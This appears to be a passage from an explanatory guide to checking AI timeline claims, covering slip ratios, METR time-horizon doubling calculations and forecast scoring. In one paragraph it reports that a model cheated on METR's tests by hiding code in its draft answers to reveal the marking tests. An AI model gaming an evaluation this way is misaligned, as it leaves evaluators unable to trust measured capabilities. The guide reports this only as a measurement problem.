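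A ratio of 1 or less means a product was on time, so the ten products suggest a 30% chance of meeting the March 2028 date. Extending the deadline to the end of 2028 raises the allowable ratio to about 1.3 and the chance to 40%. These are rough starting figures, partly because most of the products had much less than 29.5 months to slip.

The choice of class matters even more. OpenAI's own record would suggest that it will be early, but that record is a single goal, graded by the company itself. Someone who wants a particular answer can usually find a class that gives it, so it is better to choose the class before calculating dates, and to publish results for two or three classes if the choice is doubtful.

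### Is AI too unlike past projects?

Unlike trams, fully automated AI researchers have never been built, so we don't know that they are possible. AI might also speed up its own development, which a railway can't do. The AI Futures Project's experience shows that a correction can go out of date within months. An update to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put measured progress by July 2026 at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Applying that ratio to the rest of the scenario would have made its remaining timeline a third longer. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4% under even their most aggressive model.

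Past delays can therefore mislead in either direction, and a correction that only moves dates later will sometimes be wrong. But people on late projects have always had reasons to think theirs was different. The students in Buehler's study explained away their earlier delays as one-off problems. Much of an AI project is also ordinary work, such as delivering chips, connecting a data centre to the grid, passing safety checks and signing contracts. Slip ratios from similar work are a reasonable guide to those parts, and so to most deployment dates.

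For a capability that nobody has achieved, the reference class is more useful for widening the range of dates than for supplying a new one. A ministry planning around March 2028 could prepare for the capability to arrive in 2027 and still keep its old system running into the 2030s, though that costs more than relying on one date.

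## Checking a date against measured trends

Past projects give only a rough idea of when a fully automated AI researcher might arrive, but researchers have measured how quickly AI systems are getting better at long tasks. A reader can work out how fast the systems would have to improve to meet an announced date and compare that with the measured rate.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The usual measure is METR's time horizon, which is given in human working time, not the time an AI system can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

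METR uses well over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of them, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI agent six times on every task. Software scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

METR next fits a curve to the results, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes as a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time. One way to write it is:

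P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the chance of success is one half), and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks, but its chances vary from task to task. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help only with the mixed group.

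*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced the measure, found in 2025 that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR recalculated the trend in January 2026 with more tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues updated it again in November. The November rate below comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which took it from a report by The Information.

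| Trend | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | About 7 months |
| Since 2019, January 2026 tasks | 196 days (6.4 months) |
| Since 2023, January 2026 tasks | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| Since 2024, January 2026 tasks | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| November 2026 update | About 3.6 months |

The January rates date from before March, when METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. METR considers the 50% and 80% trends very similar, so the same rates can serve for both.

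### The required rate

If AI systems can now handle tasks of length C, they can handle tasks of length C × 2ⁿ after n doublings. Reaching a required length R therefore takes log₂(R ÷ C) doublings, and these have to fit into the time left:

required doubling time = time left ÷ log₂(R ÷ C)

The date is within the trend unless it requires a doubling time shorter than the measured one, in which case progress would have to speed up.

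OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It hasn't said how long a task the system must handle, so this example assumes a month of work, or about 167 hours. The task length that current systems can handle could be any of three figures.

An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026. Its 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The lowest figure comes from a chart OpenAI published in September, which shows how often agents succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them. Naam read the chart as showing an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes in July.

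24 ÷ log₂(167 ÷ 16) = 7.1

24 ÷ log₂(167 ÷ 3.1) = 4.2

20 ÷ log₂(167 ÷ 0.25) = 2.1

| Current level | Doublings needed | Required doubling time | Verdict on March 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (METR's tasks, 50% success) | 3.4 | 7.1 months | Within every measured trend |
| 3.1 hours (METR's tasks, 80% success) | 5.8 | 4.2 months | Within the trends since 2024 and in the November update, but not the longer ones |
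| 15 minutes (OpenAI's research tasks, 80% success) | 9.4 | 2.1 months | Faster than any measured trend |

The 3.1-hour case also looks close to the trend on a different index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. Naam notes that a rise of about five points on the index has accompanied each doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The index has been rising by 14 points a year by Epoch's count, or 16.4 by OpenAI's internal version, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Those rates correspond to doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months, compared with the 4.2 months OpenAI needs.

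### Why the choice of measure decides the verdict

The highest and lowest starting levels differ by a factor of 64, which is six doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is a difference of two years. The month-long requirement matters less, because changing it to two months would add only one doubling.

Succeeding at half the tasks may be enough if a researcher can quickly see which results are good and throw away the rest, but not if checking a month's work takes a week. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that reliability has been the main weakness of this kind of AI.

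OpenAI's tasks most closely match what its automated researcher would do, but the results are harder to interpret than METR's. An AI classifier grades them, and OpenAI leaves out tasks with an unclear outcome. Its staff also give agents different work as the models improve. If they delegate harder tasks, the success rate can stay flat while the agents get better.

In November OpenAI published newer figures. Between March and October, agents' success without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A rough curve through the middle of each group puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. To reach 167 hours by March 2028, it would have to double almost twice as fast:

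17 ÷ log₂(167 ÷ 2.2) = 2.7

This estimate rests on only two groups of tasks, so it could easily be off by a month or two. At 80% success, Naam puts the October horizon at 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. He gets nine minutes from a similar chart by Google. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly since June than METR's trend implies. So OpenAI's real tasks suggest a date after March 2028 at either success rate, unless progress speeds up considerably.

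Even these figures don't show how much agents' success varied by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

A time horizon also doesn't measure whether a system can set its own research questions, as Fortune (2026) describes the 2028 system doing. METR's original tasks come with the question already chosen. None of the evaluations that AI models designed for METR in November was good enough to use, but METR rated the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Faisal reports that a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". This is progress, but a few ratings aren't enough to calculate a doubling time.

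### The trend argument about Anthropic's date

In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that powerful AI by early 2027 had only a 6% chance. His main evidence was METR's trend, which he said implied a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours by the end of 2026. That was far short of the automated research engineering needed by then to meet Anthropic's date.

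METR published results at both levels on 8 May 2026, almost eight months early.

Part of the error came from the choice of trend. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, so reaching 16 hours by the end of 2026 would have taken a doubling every six months. But Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had put that year's doubling time at around 135 days, or four and a half months. METR's change of tasks in January accounts for some of the rest, since it raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%. With the faster trend and the new starting level, the sum comes out differently:

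137 minutes × 1.55 = 212 minutes

135 days × log₂(960 ÷ 212) = 294 days

Counting from early August 2025, that gives late May 2026, within a few weeks of the actual result. This is much easier to see in hindsight, because in November 2025 the faster rate was based on less than a year of data, and a cautious forecaster had good reason to give weight to the longer trend.

Other forecasters also predicted slow progress. The median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute survey that closed on 11 May expected the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The experts' median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, but with a four-month doubling time it would arrive by September 2026.

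#### Does this make Anthropic's date more likely?

Progress was faster than Greenblatt's argument assumed, but his argument also depended on how METR's horizons translate into real work. He guessed that AI systems could handle tasks only half as long when the tasks were picked at random from an AI company's own engineering. By that rule, a 16-hour METR horizon becomes eight hours, or about one working day. His schedule for people who believe Anthropic's date required that task length in March 2026, so AI was on schedule by this measure.

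Progress then fell behind the schedule, which called for two-week tasks by June and tasks of many months by September. In its November update, METR put GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, at about one working week. Halving that gives 20 hours, compared with the 80 hours due in June. Even that may be too high, since OpenAI's agents reached only about 2.2 hours on the company's own tasks in October.

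The required-rate formula gives a similar answer. Greenblatt describes a deliberately aggressive forecast in which AI automates engineering once it can reliably do multi-month tasks, and powerful AI follows soon afterwards. Suppose that means 500-hour tasks at 80% success by the end of April 2027. From 3.1 hours in March 2026:

13 ÷ log₂(500 ÷ 3.1) = 1.8

AI would need a doubling every 1.8 months, twice as fast as METR's latest rate of one every 3.6 months. At METR's rate, it would reach that level in about May 2028. Greenblatt thought automating engineering could take longer than such a forecast assumes, partly because beating the best engineers is harder than beating good ones, and partly because the last few missing skills may be the hardest to train. He wrote that powerful AI might come another one to four years after engineering is automated.

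The argument is now weaker on one point. Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research only modestly until it had automated most engineering, but METR has since estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI and, with little confidence, saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement.

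Dividing the 3.6-month doubling time by 1.9 would almost meet Anthropic's date, but it would probably count some of the same acceleration twice, because the 3.6 months already reflects models from 2026.

### Where the measurements break down

METR calls horizons above 16 hours unreliable because only five of the 228 tasks it used until the autumn were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. When a model solves most of the hardest tasks, METR can't tell how much harder the tasks could get before the model would fail.

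The uncertainty was already large below that level, as the confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 shows. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." For the March 2028 date, the two ends of that interval give very different required doubling times:

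25 ÷ log₂(167 ÷ 5.3) = 5.0 months

25 ÷ log₂(167 ÷ 66) = 18.7 months

Cheating can change the result even more. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. For example, the model hid code in its draft answers to reveal the tests METR would use to mark them. Depending on how METR scored these attempts, the 50% horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, and METR considered neither figure reliable. At 11.3 hours, the horizon would have to double every 5.4 months for OpenAI to reach month-long tasks by March 2028. At 270 hours, OpenAI would already have reached them in June 2026.

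METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences: software can mark every task, none involves working with other people or agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few are ruined by a single mistake. In METR's original paper, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Those models are now old, but the difference still matters because developers can use automatic marking to train a model by trial and error. Newsroom America notes that this is much harder when success is vague or slow to appear. Horizons on easily checked tasks could therefore keep growing faster than horizons on the rest.

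METR's human times are biased because its testers come to each task without background knowledge, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project might do a "two-hour" task in much less time, so a month on METR's scale may be a good deal less than a month of an experienced researcher's work. Time horizons can differ far more between fields. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR examined areas such as self-driving and computer use and found similar growth from very different starting points.

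METR has begun to replace its old tasks. For its September review of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five difficult tasks, including a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The November update added much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long most of them take people, because few people will spend weeks on a test. The 3.6-month doubling time therefore depends partly on how accurate those estimates are.

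METR has also tried measuring money instead of time. An "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. METR tested six models on that training contest and got results between $0 and $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. People had spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. An employer might find this measure more useful than a time horizon, but it comes from a single project and can't yet show a trend.

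The formula assumes that the doubling time stays constant. That assumption described 2019 to early 2025 well, when a steady exponential fitted METR's data much better than a straight line. But a curve that later levels off looks almost exponential early on, so the data can't show when growth might slow.

It is therefore worth repeating the calculation whenever new figures appear. OpenAI's research tasks offer a convenient checkpoint. If their 50% horizon was about 2.2 hours in October 2026 and has to reach 167 by March 2028, it should pass about eight hours by March 2027:

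2.2 × 2^(5 ÷ 2.7) = 7.9

If OpenAI's agents still fail most day-long tasks that spring, the company will need an even faster rate for its last 12 months.

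## Scoring forecasts and correcting them

Once a date has passed, readers can score everyone who gave it a probability. A single score means little, because unlikely things happen. Comparing people's average scores over many forecasts shows whose probabilities were closest to the truth and how to adjust their next ones.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, counting an outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0, for a forecaster who is always certain and right, to 1, for one who is always certain and wrong.

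Suppose a company announces ten dates and meets four. One customer believes every announcement and states 100% each time, a more careful one states 70%, and a sceptic states 40%:

100%: (4 × 0² + 6 × 1²) ÷ 10 = 0.60

70%: (4 × 0.3² + 6 × 0.7²) ÷ 10 = 0.33

40%: (4 × 0.6² + 6 × 0.4²) ÷ 10 = 0.24

Someone who ignored the announcements and gave every date a 50% chance would score 0.25, which is better than even the careful customer did. The sceptic got the average right but didn't distinguish the four dates the company would meet from the six it would miss. A customer who gave those four 70% and the other six 20% would score 0.06.

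Squaring the differences gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes a date has a 40% chance expects a score of 0.24 if she states 40%, and any other number makes her expected score worse. With plain differences she would do better by exaggerating:

stating 40%: 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48

stating 0%: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.40

Some published scores use a different scale. On the Forecasting Research Institute's Brier Index, a forecaster who always guesses 50% scores 50% and one with perfect foresight scores 100%, so higher is better. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that this change of scale doesn't alter the rankings.

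### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is again better. These are the scores for the same ten dates:

| Probability stated each time | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | Infinite |
| 70% | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.24 | 0.67 |

One failed certainty makes the whole average infinite, so it is sensible to forbid 0% and 100% when using this score.

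The choice of score matters most for rare events. Suppose one adviser gives a dangerous capability a 1% chance of arriving this year, another gives it 0.1%, and it arrives. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9 because the first adviser thought the event ten times as likely.

The gap between two forecasters' logarithmic scores also measures how strongly an outcome favours one of them, because it is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave that outcome. For example, a gap of 0.63 corresponds to the ratio of 1.88 calculated earlier for a miss on Anthropic's early-2027 date.

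### Scoring a whole range of dates

A forecaster who gives a probability for each of several years deserves credit for being close. The ranked probability score provides this by treating each year as a separate question, "Will it have happened by then?", and adding up the squared differences. Suppose a system arrives during 2028:

| | By end of 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
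| What happened | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Spread-out forecast | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 0.48 |
| Certain of 2027 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Certain of 2030 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 |

If a forecaster names a single year, her score is the number of years she was off. The spread-out forecast scored about the same as a single date that was half a year off.

### Events that have not happened yet

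Now suppose it is the end of 2027 and the system hasn't arrived. The columns for 2026 and 2027 can already be scored, which gives the spread-out forecast a provisional 0.10 and the forecaster who was certain of 2027 a 1.00. The forecaster who was certain of 2030 has a perfect 0, as would someone who said "never".

The logarithmic score also works when the system hasn't arrived yet. The spread-out forecast gave a 70% chance that the system would still be missing at this point, so it scores −ln(0.70), or 0.36. Medical researchers treat patients who are still alive at the end of a trial the same way, because they know only that these patients lived past the end of the trial.

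Counting only settled forecasts is a mistake because it favors the optimists. A forecast that something will happen by 2030 can come true at any time, but it can't fail until 2030 is over. Suppose ten such forecasts are open, four will come true, and two of those do so by the end of 2027. Anyone who counts the settled cases then will find the optimists right two times out of two. Scoring all ten on the same day avoids this bias.

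Early results also leave out questions with long time limits. ForecastBench is a public test of AI forecasting. Only a fraction of its questions have resolved, and most of those had the shortest time limits, according to Good Judgment, a forecasting firm with a stake in how human forecasters compare with AI.

### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

Few groups of AI forecasts are old enough to score. One of the best comes from AI Impacts' 2016 survey and covers 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. For each task, the surveyed researchers estimated how many years it would be before the task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible.

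In February 2023, Rethink Priorities checked which tasks AI had publicly achieved. The survey had called a task feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year of deciding to try. Rethink Priorities therefore scored the researchers' forecasts for the first five and a half years, and allowed the labs one more year to achieve the tasks. It judged that AI had achieved ten of the 32.

Sorting its list by the researchers' median forecasts gives a calibration table:

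| Forecast chance within 5.5 years | Tasks | Achieved | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 | 100% |

A well-calibrated group's share would fall within the stated range in every row. The share in the 50–89% row is below its range, but one more success among the row's seven tasks would have brought it into range.

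To calculate a Brier score, Rethink Priorities rounded each forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, mostly downwards:

(4 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81 + 14 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01) ÷ 32 = 0.21

The rounding is harsh on the researchers because it treats a forecast of 40% as 10%. Their score of 0.21 is still better than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. It would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to be done 1.5 times sooner (0.29). So as a group, their forecasts were neither much too late nor much too early.

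But someone who gave every task a 31% chance, the share of tasks that AI achieved, would also have scored 0.21. This is a demanding comparison, because nobody knew that share in 2016.

The result also depends on a few judgements. Rethink Priorities first published a score of 0.19, then changed its mind about two tasks after readers objected. It decided that AI hadn't beaten the best StarCraft players on the survey's terms, but that AI could explain its own moves in games. The StarCraft change didn't affect the score, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. The score rose only because of the game-explaining task, which counted as a 10% forecast.

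Another reader argued that Microsoft's Bing chatbot could write a good high-school essay. The post's author agreed but did not change the score because the chatbot had come out too late. Counting it would have raised the score to 0.24.

The opposite problem arose with Angry Birds. The researchers gave AI a 90% chance of beating people at the game within six years. Rethink Priorities counted the milestone as not achieved, though probably no lab had seriously tried.

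Some evidence also suggests that the 2016 group was lucky. A reader doing a similar analysis found that researchers in the 2022 edition of the survey still placed some of these tasks about five years away. AI had already achieved at least one of them, and ChatGPT achieved several more within months.

### Correcting the next forecast

Readers can use a person's track record to adjust that person's next forecast. The customer gave each of ten dates a 70% chance of being met, and the company met four. The crudest correction is to read her next 70% as 40%.

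She may say 90% next time, though, and she has no record at 90%. One solution is to apply the same correction to the odds. A probability of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33, and 40% means odds of 2 to 3, or 0.67, so her odds were 3.5 times too high. Her 90% then becomes 72%:

9 ÷ 3.5 = 2.57

2.57 ÷ (1 + 2.57) = 0.72

Platt scaling is a more flexible version, which can also move extreme probabilities towards the middle or moderate ones away from it. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims about AI forecasters, gives an example in which it improved a language model's Brier score on 177 questions from 0.0999 to 0.0934. The human crowd had scored 0.0952, so this correction alone put the model ahead. According to the review, such comparisons are hard to trust because the researchers used questions whose answers were already known and may have leaked to the model. A fair test involves fitting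 the correction to old forecasts and then trying it on new ones.

A company with good records could use recalibration to adjust each person's forecasts and Cooke's method to decide how much weight each person's forecasts get in a group.

#### How little ten outcomes prove

Ten dates are too few to justify lowering the customer's estimate from 70% to 40%. If 70% had been right for every date, the company would still have had about a 1 in 20 chance of meeting four or fewer. The standard 95% confidence interval for four dates met out of ten runs from 12% to 74%, which includes 70%. For 40 out of 100, it would run from about 30% to 50%.

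A more cautious correction blends the record with the original claim. Suppose we treat her 70% as if it rested on ten earlier dates, of which the company met seven. Adding the ten new ones gives:

(7 + 4) ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.55

After 100 new dates with 40 successes, the same method gives 43%. The choice of ten imaginary dates is arbitrary, and someone with more faith in her judgement could use 20. If one chip shortage delayed several of the ten real dates, those ten should count as fewer.

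Small samples make it just as hard to tell which of two forecasters is better. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points, which was statistically significant.

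### Benchmark scores and effects in the world

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked 421 people, recruited mainly through X and its newsletter, to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI and the organisers compared the median forecasts with what happened.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
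|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

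The forecasts for the five benchmarks were good overall. Two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high.

The forecasts of AI's effects were worse. Even these enthusiasts expected only about half the revenue that the companies reached, and they expected more than three times as much public concern as there was. The revenue forecasts were low partly because the survey gave respondents an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the companies were already at about $6.4 billion. But tripling the correct figure, which is the high end of the growth many respondents expected, would still have given only $19.2 billion.

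They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three:

(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) ÷ 3 = 0.26

This is slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time, though three questions are too few to prove much. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that forecast.

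#### Experts and superforecasters

People who follow AI less closely have been slower to expect progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, including domain experts and superforecasters, who have outstanding records on earlier questions. By 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, domain experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the results AI then achieved on four tests, while superforecasters had given 9.7%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

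The same forecasters expected machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air to capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, depending on the group, but the machines captured 0.01 million. They underestimated progress in software but greatly overestimated progress in physical equipment, which is a reason not to correct AI capability dates and deployment dates by the same amount.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that assumed existing trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a lot, but even the median didn't clearly beat that rule.

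The Forecasting Research Institute has since started a three-year panel that makes monthly forecasts about AI. In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

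The apparent error of about five years was a miss of three problems. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15, so the forecast of 14% meant about two, and GPT-5.2 had solved five. The panel's forecast for METR's time horizon at the end of 2026 is stronger evidence that the panel was too cautious, because AI had almost reached the predicted level by May.

#### Grading a scenario

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their scenario *AI 2027* in February 2026 by estimating how fast each measure was changing compared with the scenario. They put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace.

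That figure depends on how they averaged. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives 75%, because seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. They averaged by category instead because they considered computing power less informative, and they published both results.

AI systems' scores for fixing software rose much more slowly than in the scenario. They were forecast to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion compared with a forecast of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. After the grading, revenue pulled further ahead and valuation roughly caught up, according to an exchange on Second Thoughts.

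Whether time horizons grew as fast as predicted depends on which prediction is used. They had grown at 1.04 times the pace in the forecasters' own model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in a graph that the forecasters had published with an error in it.

The authors could be well calibrated even with a pace of 65%. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. For a well-calibrated forecaster, events should come later than the median about half the time. To judge the authors' calibration, readers would need to score the full range of dates they gave rather than the single scenario.

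#### Sixty-nine predictions without probabilities

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions each year for the next 12 months and grades them in the following edition. Of the 69 it had graded by 2026, it counted 33 (48%) as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. With half credit for the partly correct predictions, the score is 57%.

The authors grade their own forecasts, but they leave the original wording unchanged and publish a reason for each verdict. They give no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or tell whether 48% is good. They would have scored much higher if they had predicted only obvious things.

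Up to the 2024 edition, the predictions scored higher on companies' products and behaviour (75%, with half credit) than on hardware (44%) or on investment and geopolitics (38% each). Investment and geopolitics had only four predictions each, so changing one verdict could have moved either score by up to 25 percentage points.

The authors say their misses were mostly about timing. In 2023, for example, they predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. They graded this as wrong, though it came true later. A forecast that gets the direction right but the date wrong is still of little help to someone who planned around the date.

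### Does accuracy on short questions carry over?

Most of these forecasts covered a few years at most, and many could be checked against a published number. AGI may be much further off, and people disagree about what would count as AGI. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a similar difficulty with forecasts of catastrophes. Forecasters wait a long time to learn whether they were right, and good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

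The main problem in checking the calibration of AGI forecasts is the lack of comparable past forecasts, not that AGI can arrive only once. Each election also happens only once, but we can judge a forecaster's calibration across hundreds of them. For AGI, we would need hundreds of long-range, loosely worded questions with recorded probabilities and known answers, and hardly anybody has collected them.

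In a 2015 study, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when advanced AI would arrive. Sarma and colleagues cite the study's finding that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Most of the historical predictions were informal and had vague targets. The similarity gives no reason to trust a date just because an expert chose it, though it doesn't prove that later experts will be wrong.

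In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions barely correlated with their views on long-term risks. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. We therefore can't yet use near-term scores to decide which of these groups to believe about the 2030s, though 38 questions, many of them not about AI, may be too few to reveal a real connection.

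Events are harder to forecast the further away they are. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as well as ordinary forecasters could judge events 60 days away. That is a large advantage, but 300 days is still much less than ten years.

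A change in the type of question can also make forecasts less accurate. AI forecasters now match the best people on ordinary questions, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions.

#### Intermediate milestones

One response is to score forecasts of events expected on the way to AGI. Sarma and colleagues recommend more forecasting tournaments of this kind. The next batch of questions from the 2022 tournament can be scored in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%.

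Milestones help only if people agree about what they imply. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away. An important difference is that Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poorer guide to AGI than Lifland does, so both could predict every benchmark correctly for years and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

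#### Questions chosen for what they would reveal

Questions are more useful when their answers would change somebody's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would move their estimates the most.

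An invented case shows how to measure this. A forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance by 2032. She thinks there is a 40% chance that AI agents will complete most month-long projects by the end of 2027, and if they do, she would raise her 30% to 55%. To be consistent, she would have to lower it to about 13% if they don't:

0.40 × 0.55 + 0.60 × 0.13 = 0.30

She therefore expects the answer to move her estimate by about 20 points, up or down. A benchmark that would move it by only one or two points isn't worth much of her time. If she writes these numbers down beforehand, others can check in 2028 whether she changed her mind.

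METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot of this approach. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters predicted how AI would affect society, given several hypothetical results from tests of AI's research ability.

Forecasters can also settle a vague question by vote. For its monthly panel, the Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI's arrival as the point when more than half the panellists agree that it exists under a written definition. This gives forecasters a way to resolve the question, but they are then predicting the panel's vote rather than AGI's arrival itself.

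According to the discussion below *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct an earlier result because it had asked what share of panellists would choose each of several scenarios, then reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. Someone certain that 30% would choose a scenario and someone only fairly sure would both have answered "30%".

#### Regular public updates

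Forecasters can also publish new estimates on a schedule and keep the old ones visible. The institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, then asked again nine months later. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20 on a ten-level scale and the superforecasters' by 0.39. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

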